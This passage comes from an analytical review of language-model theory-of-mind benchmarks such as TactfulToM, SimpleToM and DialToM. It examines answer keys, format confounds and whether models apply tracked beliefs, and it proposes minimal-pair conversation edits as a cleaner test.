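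The rise may be due to chance. At its level 1 rate, DeepSeek-V3 would have got six of the 23 level 3 lists right, so the increase amounts to three conversations. In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* that accompanies the paper, Liu, Pretty and colleagues (2025) say that they ran each model only once and report no error bars.

The explanation also raises a question about the answer key. The test question, as worded, requires checking who has access to the truth. That check would be a mistake only if a character also had to know the kind intention, in which case the observer would never qualify. A model that checked access would then wrongly include the observer at level 1 and correctly leave the observer out at level 3, so its score would rise.

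If the key does include the observer at level 1, the same rise would suggest a different mistake. A model might leave the observer out because the observer was not there when the liar told the lie, which would be wrong at level 1 and right at level 3. So the scores alone cannot show whether DeepSeek-V3 was right about the observer and the key was odd, or the key was right and DeepSeek-V3 was wrong.

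The human score is some evidence that the answer key includes the observer. Suppose people always listed the observer at levels 1 and 2, which should make up about two thirds of the conversations they were given, and the key never did. They would get one character in four wrong in those conversations and could score at most 83%. They scored almost 91%, so they must often have agreed with the key about the observer. It is possible that both left the observer out, though this seems less likely at level 1, where the observer has heard the truth. Liu and colleagues chart how often models added a wrong character, left out a right one or did both, but not which character it was.

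### Do models track beliefs but fail to use them?

Liu and colleagues conclude that models can track mental states but fail to apply them to white lies. They base this mainly on models scoring much lower on lie-detectability questions than on belief questions. Their two possible explanations are that models cannot use what they have tracked, or that their success at tracking beliefs is superficial. This conclusion is plausible, since the models tested in *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* often overlooked what a character knew when predicting the character's next action.

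But the belief scores come from multiple choice and the detectability scores from lists, where a model has to get every character right. As with the other question types, the breakdown by level matches the totals for step-by-step prompting, which are 6 correct lists for GPT-4o and 23 for DeepSeek-V3. The next table gives scores calculated from the published percentages, which are consistent with a total of 84 lists and 252 yes-or-no questions.

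| Model | List, direct | List, step by step | Yes or no, direct | Yes or no, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33% | 7% | 45% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24% | 27% | 47% | 54% |

While GPT-4o's yes-or-no score improved, its number of correct lists fell from 28 to 6, probably because the scoring program could not handle lists that came with reasoning. When both models answered directly, GPT-4o got more lists right than DeepSeek-V3, although the breakdown by level suggests the opposite.

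A fairer test of the claim is to compare lie detectability with information accessibility in the same format and without step-by-step prompting. These percentages are also calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Accessibility, list | Detectability, list | Accessibility, yes or no | Detectability, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42% | 33% | 74% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56% | 24% | 66% | 47% |
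| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 24% | 82% | 62% |
| o1 | 37% | 5% | 57% | 48% |
| o3-mini | 30% | 21% | 68% | 56% |
| QwQ | 26% | 12% | 62% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 | 25% | 8% | 66% | 64% |
| Llama-3.3 | 22% | 6% | 74% | 69% |

Part of the claim holds, because all eight models did worse on detectability questions in both formats. The difference therefore isn't just a result of comparing lists with multiple choice, but its size varies widely. On lists, DeepSeek-V3 scored 32 points lower on detectability, far too large a gap to be chance, while GPT-4o scored only 9 points lower, which could be chance.

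GPT-4o's gap on lists also comes entirely from one class of lie, confidence enhancement, where it got 21 of 32 accessibility lists right but only 4 of 16 detectability lists. Without that class, GPT-4o scores 35% on both, while DeepSeek-V3 still scores 49% on accessibility and 26% on detectability. The example from this class is David's compliment to Lily, and it is hard to say who knows the "precise correct answer" to whether she is very talented at music.

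### Failing to notice the lie

The models may have done worse on detectability questions because they first had to decide whether the statement was true, whereas an accessibility question states the information. TactfulToM's answerability lists are an even closer comparison, because they end with the same instruction to name everyone who knows the precise correct answer. GPT-4o got 65% of those right and DeepSeek-V3 76%. But there the instruction follows the question "Who discussed this?", which is much easier for models than "Was it true?"

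GPT-4o answered only 46 of the 84 comprehension questions correctly. In the other 38 conversations, it presumably took the lie as true and so had a reason to list the target. If all 28 of its correct detectability lists came from the 46 conversations in which it recognised the falsehood, it got 61% of those right, well above its accessibility score. The same calculation gives DeepSeek-V3 20 out of 45, or 44%, still below its accessibility score of 56%. These percentages are upper limits, since a model can also produce the right list after misjudging the lie.

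DeepSeek-V3 evidently did this at least once, because with step-by-step prompting it got nine detectability lists right at level 3 but only eight comprehension questions. At level 1, the gap was reversed and much larger. It correctly identified the statement as false in 27 of the 34 conversations but got only nine lists right, so in at least 18 conversations it identified the falsehood and still gave the wrong list of people who knew.

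Those 18 conversations are the best evidence for Liu and colleagues' claim. A formatting problem is a less likely explanation here than for GPT-4o, because step-by-step prompting hardly changed DeepSeek-V3's list scores. The disagreement about the observer could still explain many of the 18, because it would affect every list at level 1.

### Two formats that disagree

The yes-or-no scores don't depend on getting a whole list right, so they could in principle settle this, but the two formats rank the models very differently. Llama-3.3 and Qwen2.5 have the highest yes-or-no scores on detectability. On lists, they have two of the three lowest scores above o1's. GPT-4o has the highest list score, but its yes-or-no score is slightly below chance.

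The yes-or-no and list results are hardest to reconcile for "Santa is real" lies. OpenAI's o1 got all 27 yes-or-no answers right but none of the nine lists. GPT-4o got six of the nine lists right, so it should have got at least 18 yes-or-no answers right if it judged each character the same way in both formats, but it got only 15. Either the models gave inconsistent answers across the two formats or the formats have different answer keys.

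The wording may also have caused errors. If the yes-or-no version follows the template for answerability, the prompt contains two yes-or-no questions, one about whether the statement was true and one about whether Marithza knows the answer. A model may answer the first one. In confidence enhancement, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini each got 16 of 48 answers right, or one in three. Each conversation has three such questions, about the accomplice, the observer and the target. A model would get this score by answering "no" to all three if the accomplice and the observer know the truth, or "yes" to all three if the answer key doesn't count the observer as knowing it.

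Anyone with the models' replies could tell which it was from the level 1 answers about the observer alone. If DeepSeek-V3 usually left the observer out and the key includes the observer, the model failed to use information it could have tracked. If it listed the observer and was marked wrong, the low score is weak evidence about its theory of mind.

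## Do the question types isolate what they are meant to?

Liu and colleagues find that models do much better on belief questions than on lie-detectability questions, and conclude that models can track who knows what but fail to use that information. The general argument is that if question B requires everything question A requires plus one more step, a model that passes A and fails B must be unable to take that step.

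### What has to be equal

Comparing questions A and B works only if B is harder solely because of its extra step. The two questions need the same answer format, equally clear wording and equally tempting wrong answers, and the answer key has to be right for both. Neither question can have a shortcut, because a model could use it to get A right without the ability A is meant to test, or to get B right without being able to do the extra step.

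The answers also have to be about the same conversations. If a model gets 80% of A questions and 50% of B questions right, it passes A and fails B in somewhere between 30% and 50% of the conversations. If it often fails A and passes B, then answering B doesn't really require being able to answer A.

Few of the comparisons in FANToM and TactfulToM meet all these conditions.

| Comparison | Same format? | Main problem |
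|---|---|---|
| Accessibility and answerability, FANToM | Yes | Stating the fact also helps the model find the right moment |
| Accessibility and answerability, TactfulToM | Yes | Both questions state the information, so there is nothing extra to find |
| First- and second-order belief, FANToM | Yes | A model can ignore the outer character |
| First- and second-order belief, ToMATO | Yes | A language model wrote the answers |
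| Comprehension and justification | Yes | Neither requires the other, and "no" is always the right answer to the first |
| Belief and lie ability | Yes | The lie-ability options add "because", and the same form is always correct |
| Accessibility and lie detectability | Yes | The model must first see that the statement is false, and the key for the observer is uncertain |
| Belief and lie detectability | No | Multiple choice against lists, plus the problems in the row above |

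FANToM's yes-or-no questions about accessibility and answerability come closest to isolating what they are meant to. Liu and colleagues' main conclusion depends on the weakest comparison, which is in the last row.

Attaching a reason to an answer option can change a model's answer. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that picks from fixed options and returns a probability for each, on 249 theory of mind questions it had previously answered correctly. Jev got 96% right again when the options came without reasons, but 25% when each option came with a reason and the right answer and a wrong one had each other's reasons. Lie-ability options also attach a reason to a statement, so a model could fail these questions because of the reasons even if it can correctly identify what Pearl believes.

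### Mouldy crisps

A cleaner test of the gap between tracking and applying comes from Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*. Each of its 1,147 stories has two sentences. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to answer three questions, each with two options:

- Mental state: is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
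- Behaviour: will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- Judgement: Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable?

The stories leave readers to infer that Mary didn't see the mould, which requires knowing that people can't see into a can of Pringles. Language models wrote 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those in which three annotators found nothing wrong.

The 2026 version of the paper includes GPT-5. These are percentages of correct answers, and guessing would get 50%.

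| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1 | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 97.0 | 67.8 | 26.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 91.8 | 22.1 | 49.3 |

In at least 34% of the stories, GPT-5 correctly answered that the character was unaware and then chose the wrong action. Both questions are about the same story and have two options, so a difference in format can't explain the discrepancy.

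However, the correct answer to the mental-state question is always "no", because every story is about someone who is unaware of something. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, got 91.8% of these questions right, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B got only 62.1%. The smaller model probably just tends to answer "no". GPT-5's score of 98.5% therefore doesn't prove that it worked out what Mary could see, though it may well have. Stories in which the character can see the problem would help to settle this.

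The correct answer to the judgement question is also always "reasonable", and most of the larger models score far below chance on it. These models may take "reasonable" to refer to the outcome, and buying mouldy crisps is a bad outcome. Gu and colleagues report that people answer the three questions more consistently, so people evidently read it that way less often.

Some mistakes can be traced to a specific gap in the reasoning. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying it. GPT-4o reasoned step by step that the neighbour, "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake inside, would call animal control. Its reasoning did not address whether the neighbour could know about the snake.

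Gu and colleagues then showed models their own answer to the mental-state question before asking the next one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67% to 97% on behaviour and from 25% to 84% on judgement. The reminder would not have helped if the model had been unable to apply its answer about Mary, so it seems not to have worked out what she knew unless prompted, much like the models in *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* GPT-4o improved from 50% to 83% on behaviour but only from 15% to 42% on judgement, so it had some further difficulty with judging.

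A reminder contains a question and an answer, and either could help. Chung and colleagues separated the two for Jev and found that most of its improvement on later questions came from seeing the related question. The effect of the answer, which is the predicted mental state, varied by task.

Chung and colleagues also ran 891 SimpleToM questions on newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna got 49.7% right and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 67.0%. These totals combine the question types, so they don't show whether the gap has narrowed. They may also depend heavily on the set-up, since GPT-3.5 scored 55.2% in this run but at most 36.5% on any of the three question types in Gu and colleagues' tests. A different model version, selection of stories or prompt could explain that increase, but a different mix of question types could not.

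### Forecasting a conversation

*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap. It uses real dialogues from counselling, emotional support and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. In the first task, a model reads part of a dialogue and picks the best of four descriptions of a speaker's mental state, such as what the speaker wants or how much they trust the other person. In the second, it sees only a written profile of the speaker's mental states and picks which of four continuations of the dialogue fits.

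GPT-5 got 93% to 95% right on the first task and 15% to 17% on the second, depending on the type of dialogue. Most of the 14 models showed a similar drop. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, with at least 98% on the first task and 80% to 87% on the second. Yadav and colleagues conclude that most models can identify mental states but can't use them to predict what people will say.

But a model that couldn't use the profile at all would guess, and would get about 131 of the 523 questions right (25%). GPT-5 got about 84 right, so something was drawing it towards the wrong options, which GPT-4o had written to resemble the right one closely. When Yadav and colleagues replaced the wrong options with continuations from unrelated dialogues, GPT-5's score rose to 95% for counselling, 92% for emotional support and 62% for persuasion.

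The people who checked the questions also had trouble with the true continuations. Their agreement scores were 0.24 to 0.37 for these, compared with 0.57 to 0.92 for the wrong options. Only 523 of 1,000 questions passed the check. A professional counsellor then answered 20 of the remaining questions and got all of them right, which Yadav and colleagues take as proof that the questions are clear. A second expert, one of the paper's co-authors, got 16 right, and so did Gemini 3 Pro.

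Another of their experiments suggests that a model with a very low score can still have some ability to use the profile. They had GPT-4o rewrite the profiles so that none of the continuations fitted, and added the option "None of the above". Mistral 24B, which had scored between 5% and 8% on the original task, chose this option in 81% to 98% of cases with the rewritten profiles and at most 1% with the original ones. It could evidently detect when a profile ruled out every continuation, but when one did fit, it nearly always picked a similar-looking wrong one.

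The two tasks also differ because one withholds the dialogue. In a smaller sample of 100 questions, restoring the dialogue raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 28% to 65%. GPT-5 still scored only 22.5%, so the missing dialogue doesn't explain its failure. The close wrong options are still the most likely cause, perhaps combined with a real weakness in forecasting.

Other models scored much higher when given Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning. Mistral 24B's score on the counselling questions rose from 6% to 60% with Gemini's reasoning, but only to 7% with GPT-5's. Yadav and colleagues take this as evidence that Gemini has a transferable way of reasoning about mental states. But although they removed references to the option letters, they left in the arguments for eliminating options, so Mistral may simply have worked out which answer Gemini had chosen.

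### Is it the same gap as with white lies?

In SimpleToM, DialToM and TactfulToM, models seem to know what is in someone's mind but fail to use that knowledge. However, the harder questions also differ from the easier ones in other ways, which vary by benchmark.

| Benchmark | Tracking | Applying | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM | Is Mary aware of the mould? | What will she do? | The first answer is always "no" |
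| DialToM | What does the client want? | What will come next in the conversation? | No dialogue, and very similar options |
| TactfulToM | What does Pearl believe? | Who knows whether Jamey's excuse was true? | Lists in place of multiple choice, and the model has to recognise the lie |

SimpleToM gives the best evidence that the gap is real, but the likely explanation for its results doesn't apply to white lies. Its behaviour question doesn't mention knowledge, so a model has to infer that Mary's knowledge matters. The lie-detectability question explicitly asks for the characters who "know", so even a model that gets it wrong has had the kind of hint that helped Claude.

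The white-lie gap remains in matched formats, so it needs another explanation, such as failures to recognise the lie or a disputed answer key. Lie detectability also isn't an application in SimpleToM's sense, because it concerns what people know, not what they will do next. Lie ability is closer, since it connects what Jamey believes with what he says.

A model can also reveal a gap without an answer key, by contradicting itself. In the word game *Decrypto*, Alice gives her partner hints to a code, and an eavesdropper, Eve, tries to guess the code too. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that models playing Alice predicted that Eve would guess the code from their own hints. A player who expected this should have given different hints. The models may not have found better ones, but their predictions did not lead them to a safer choice.

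### The bag of popcorn

Researchers were already arguing in 2023 about whether a right answer shows any understanding of other minds. In a standard test, someone finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn. They can't see inside, so they believe it contains chocolate. The psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) recounts that GPT-3.5 passed many such tests in their original form but failed to recognise that the change removed the false belief. Also in 2023, Natalie Shapira and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks. They too found that models failed on altered versions, and suggested that earlier successes came from shallow rules of thumb.

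Those results concern old models. Because Ullman's examples may be in the training data of newer ones, *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* presents new tasks with the same kinds of alteration. Models trained to reason at length handled these more reliably. The paper attributes this to their being better at finding the right solution, and doubts that they reason about minds in a new way.

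Failure on an altered test doesn't show which step the model missed either. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2025 study by Pi and colleagues that traced many errors on Ullman's tasks to gaps in knowledge about the world. A model may understand beliefs but not connect "transparent" with being able to see the popcorn. When Pi and colleagues spelled out such implications, many of the errors disappeared.

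Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that researchers disagree partly because they mean different things by "having" theory of mind. Some mean that a model gives the same answers as people, and others mean that it reaches them by the same kind of computation.

They compare this with multiplication. A program could give correct products by looking them up in a table or by multiplying. Both methods give the same answers for every pair of numbers in the table, so the answers wouldn't reveal which one it used. Similarly, an engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever it sees a red dot. The robot would then pass the mirror test, which researchers use to check whether animals recognise themselves, even though it doesn't recognise itself.

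Under this distinction, GPT-4's success on standard tests is compatible with its failure on altered ones, because it can match human answers on familiar problems without using a human method. Hu and colleagues also warn that companies may train models on published test items, which would raise scores without changing how the models work. Altered items carry a different risk, that they can end up testing general reasoning instead of theory of mind.

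The claim that a question isolates one step is a claim about the model's computation. When Liu and colleagues say that models track mental states but can't apply them, they are describing a process inside the model, but their only evidence is its answers. Many users only need to know how the model will behave. A hospital, for example, needs to know whether an assistant will keep a diagnosis from a patient's relative, whatever happens inside it. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* similarly follows Alan Turing in treating acting as if one had a skill as equivalent to having it.

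This is a good defence of tests based on answers, as long as the tested cases resemble the ones that matter. A lookup table is useless for numbers it doesn't contain, and a model that has learned the Sally and Anne story may be just as useless when the relative has overheard half of a phone call. So even people who care only about behaviour have reason to find out which details a model's answers depend on.

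### Moving one line

A direct way to check this is to write two versions of a conversation that differ in a single cell of the access table and see whether the right answers change. In a level 1 version of the restaurant story, for example, Jamey might tell Marithza and Donyae that he is free at the weekend. Donyae then leaves, and Pearl returns from her phone call and suggests the Italian restaurant. The conversation stops there, and the questions add the excuse: suppose Jamey now tells Pearl that he has to work.

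Three changes would test different things:

- Donyae leaves just before Jamey says that he is free, so she no longer hears it.
- Pearl returns just before he says it and greets him, so she hears it and he knows that she does.
- Pearl overhears him from the hallway without his noticing. She tells Marithza this later, while Jamey is out of the room. In the original version, she tells Marithza about her phone call at that point.

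The table shows the expected answers. A dash means that the answer should stay the same.

| Question | Original | Donyae leaves earlier | Pearl returns earlier | Pearl overhears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact: is Jamey free? | Yes | – | – | – |
| Accessibility: who knows that Jamey is free? | Jamey, Marithza, Donyae | Remove Donyae | Add Pearl | Add Pearl |
| Answerability: who can answer "Is Jamey free?" | Jamey, Marithza, Donyae | Remove Donyae | Add Pearl | Add Pearl |
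| First-order belief: what does Donyae believe about Jamey's weekend? | He is free | She doesn't know | – | – |
| First-order belief: what does Pearl believe about it? | She doesn't know | – | He is free | He is free |
| Second-order belief: what does Jamey think Pearl believes? | She doesn't know | – | He is free | – |
| Comprehension: would the excuse be true? | No | – | – | – |
| Justification: why would Jamey say it? | To decline without hurting Pearl | – | Unclear | – |
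| Lie ability: could Jamey expect Pearl to believe it? | Yes | – | No | – |
| Lie detectability: who would know whether it was true? | Jamey, Marithza, Donyae | Remove Donyae | Add Pearl | Add Pearl |

The same change to the story should affect the answers to several question types, but only one name in each list should change. The justification question is best left out when Pearl returns earlier, because Jamey would have little reason to offer an excuse that Pearl knows is false.

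As in ABACUS, a pair should count as correct only if the model gets both answers right. Both versions have the same characters, topic and question wording, so a difference in difficulty can't easily explain a change in the answers. Questions whose answers should stay the same are also useful, because if Donyae's early departure changes a model's answer about Pearl, the model is reacting to the edit without identifying whom it affects.

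Having Donyae leave earlier would also help explain DeepSeek-V3's low lie-detectability scores. If the model names her in the original version but not when she leaves earlier, it can track what the observer knows, and the published answer key may be wrong. If it omits her both times, it has probably overlooked what she heard or defined "know" too strictly.

A model could pass the first two pairs with the simple rule that whoever is present knows and whoever is absent doesn't. That rule fails when Pearl overhears, because she was absent when Jamey spoke. The lie-ability and lie-detectability answers also differ in this version, so a model has to distinguish what Pearl knows from what Jamey thinks she knows to get both right.

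None of these three changes affects the answer to the comprehension question. Testing that question requires changing the truth, for example by having Jamey say while Pearl is away that he does have to work. The answer to "Would the excuse be true?" should then change from "no" to "yes".

### Tests that already use pairs

Some existing tests use parts of this design. ABACUS pairs its questions, but both questions in a pair are about the same conversation. DialToM's rewritten profiles change a person's mental states but keep the possible continuations the same.

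A pair can also test whether an answer stays the same when it should. *Mind or Message?* (2026) uses simulated negotiations in which each model has a private table showing how much it values different outcomes. Models had to work out their partner's priorities from a transcript. The researchers kept the transcript the same and changed only the model's own table, which holds no information about the partner. Models identified the partner's top priority 66.6% of the time when their own table matched the partner's priorities, but only 51.6% of the time when it was the opposite. They were partly projecting their own priorities onto the partner, which would have passed for understanding in a test with only matching tables. Quesque and Rossetti's non-merging requirement guards against this problem.

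Questions can also be paired by wording. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) replaced its control questions about a story with near-identical phrases for the model to complete, such as "At the start of the story, the book was in" and "At the end of the story, the book was in", in case differences in wording had affected the results. The overall results hardly changed. The model still tended to name the character who had moved the book, even when the right answer was the one who had put it there first.

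Single edits can also make a story less believable. BigToM, a collection of stories from 2023, varies whether a character notices an event. Gu and colleagues point to a story in which Cheng is showing a documentary with a projector and does not notice a power cut. Because a projector stops when the power fails, a reader could reasonably assume that he noticed and get the question wrong. Moving a departure by one line is less likely to cause this kind of problem, but someone would still have to check that no character answers a person who has already left.

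Liu and colleagues' published scores cover only models from 2024 and early 2025, and the nine benchmarks that Chung and colleagues ran in 2026 don't include TactfulToM. The roughly 34 level 1 conversations would be a practical first test for newer models, because they already contain a truth that some characters hear and others miss. With 34 pairs, a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. That is too wide to rank similar models, but narrow enough to identify one that rarely accounts for Donyae's absence.
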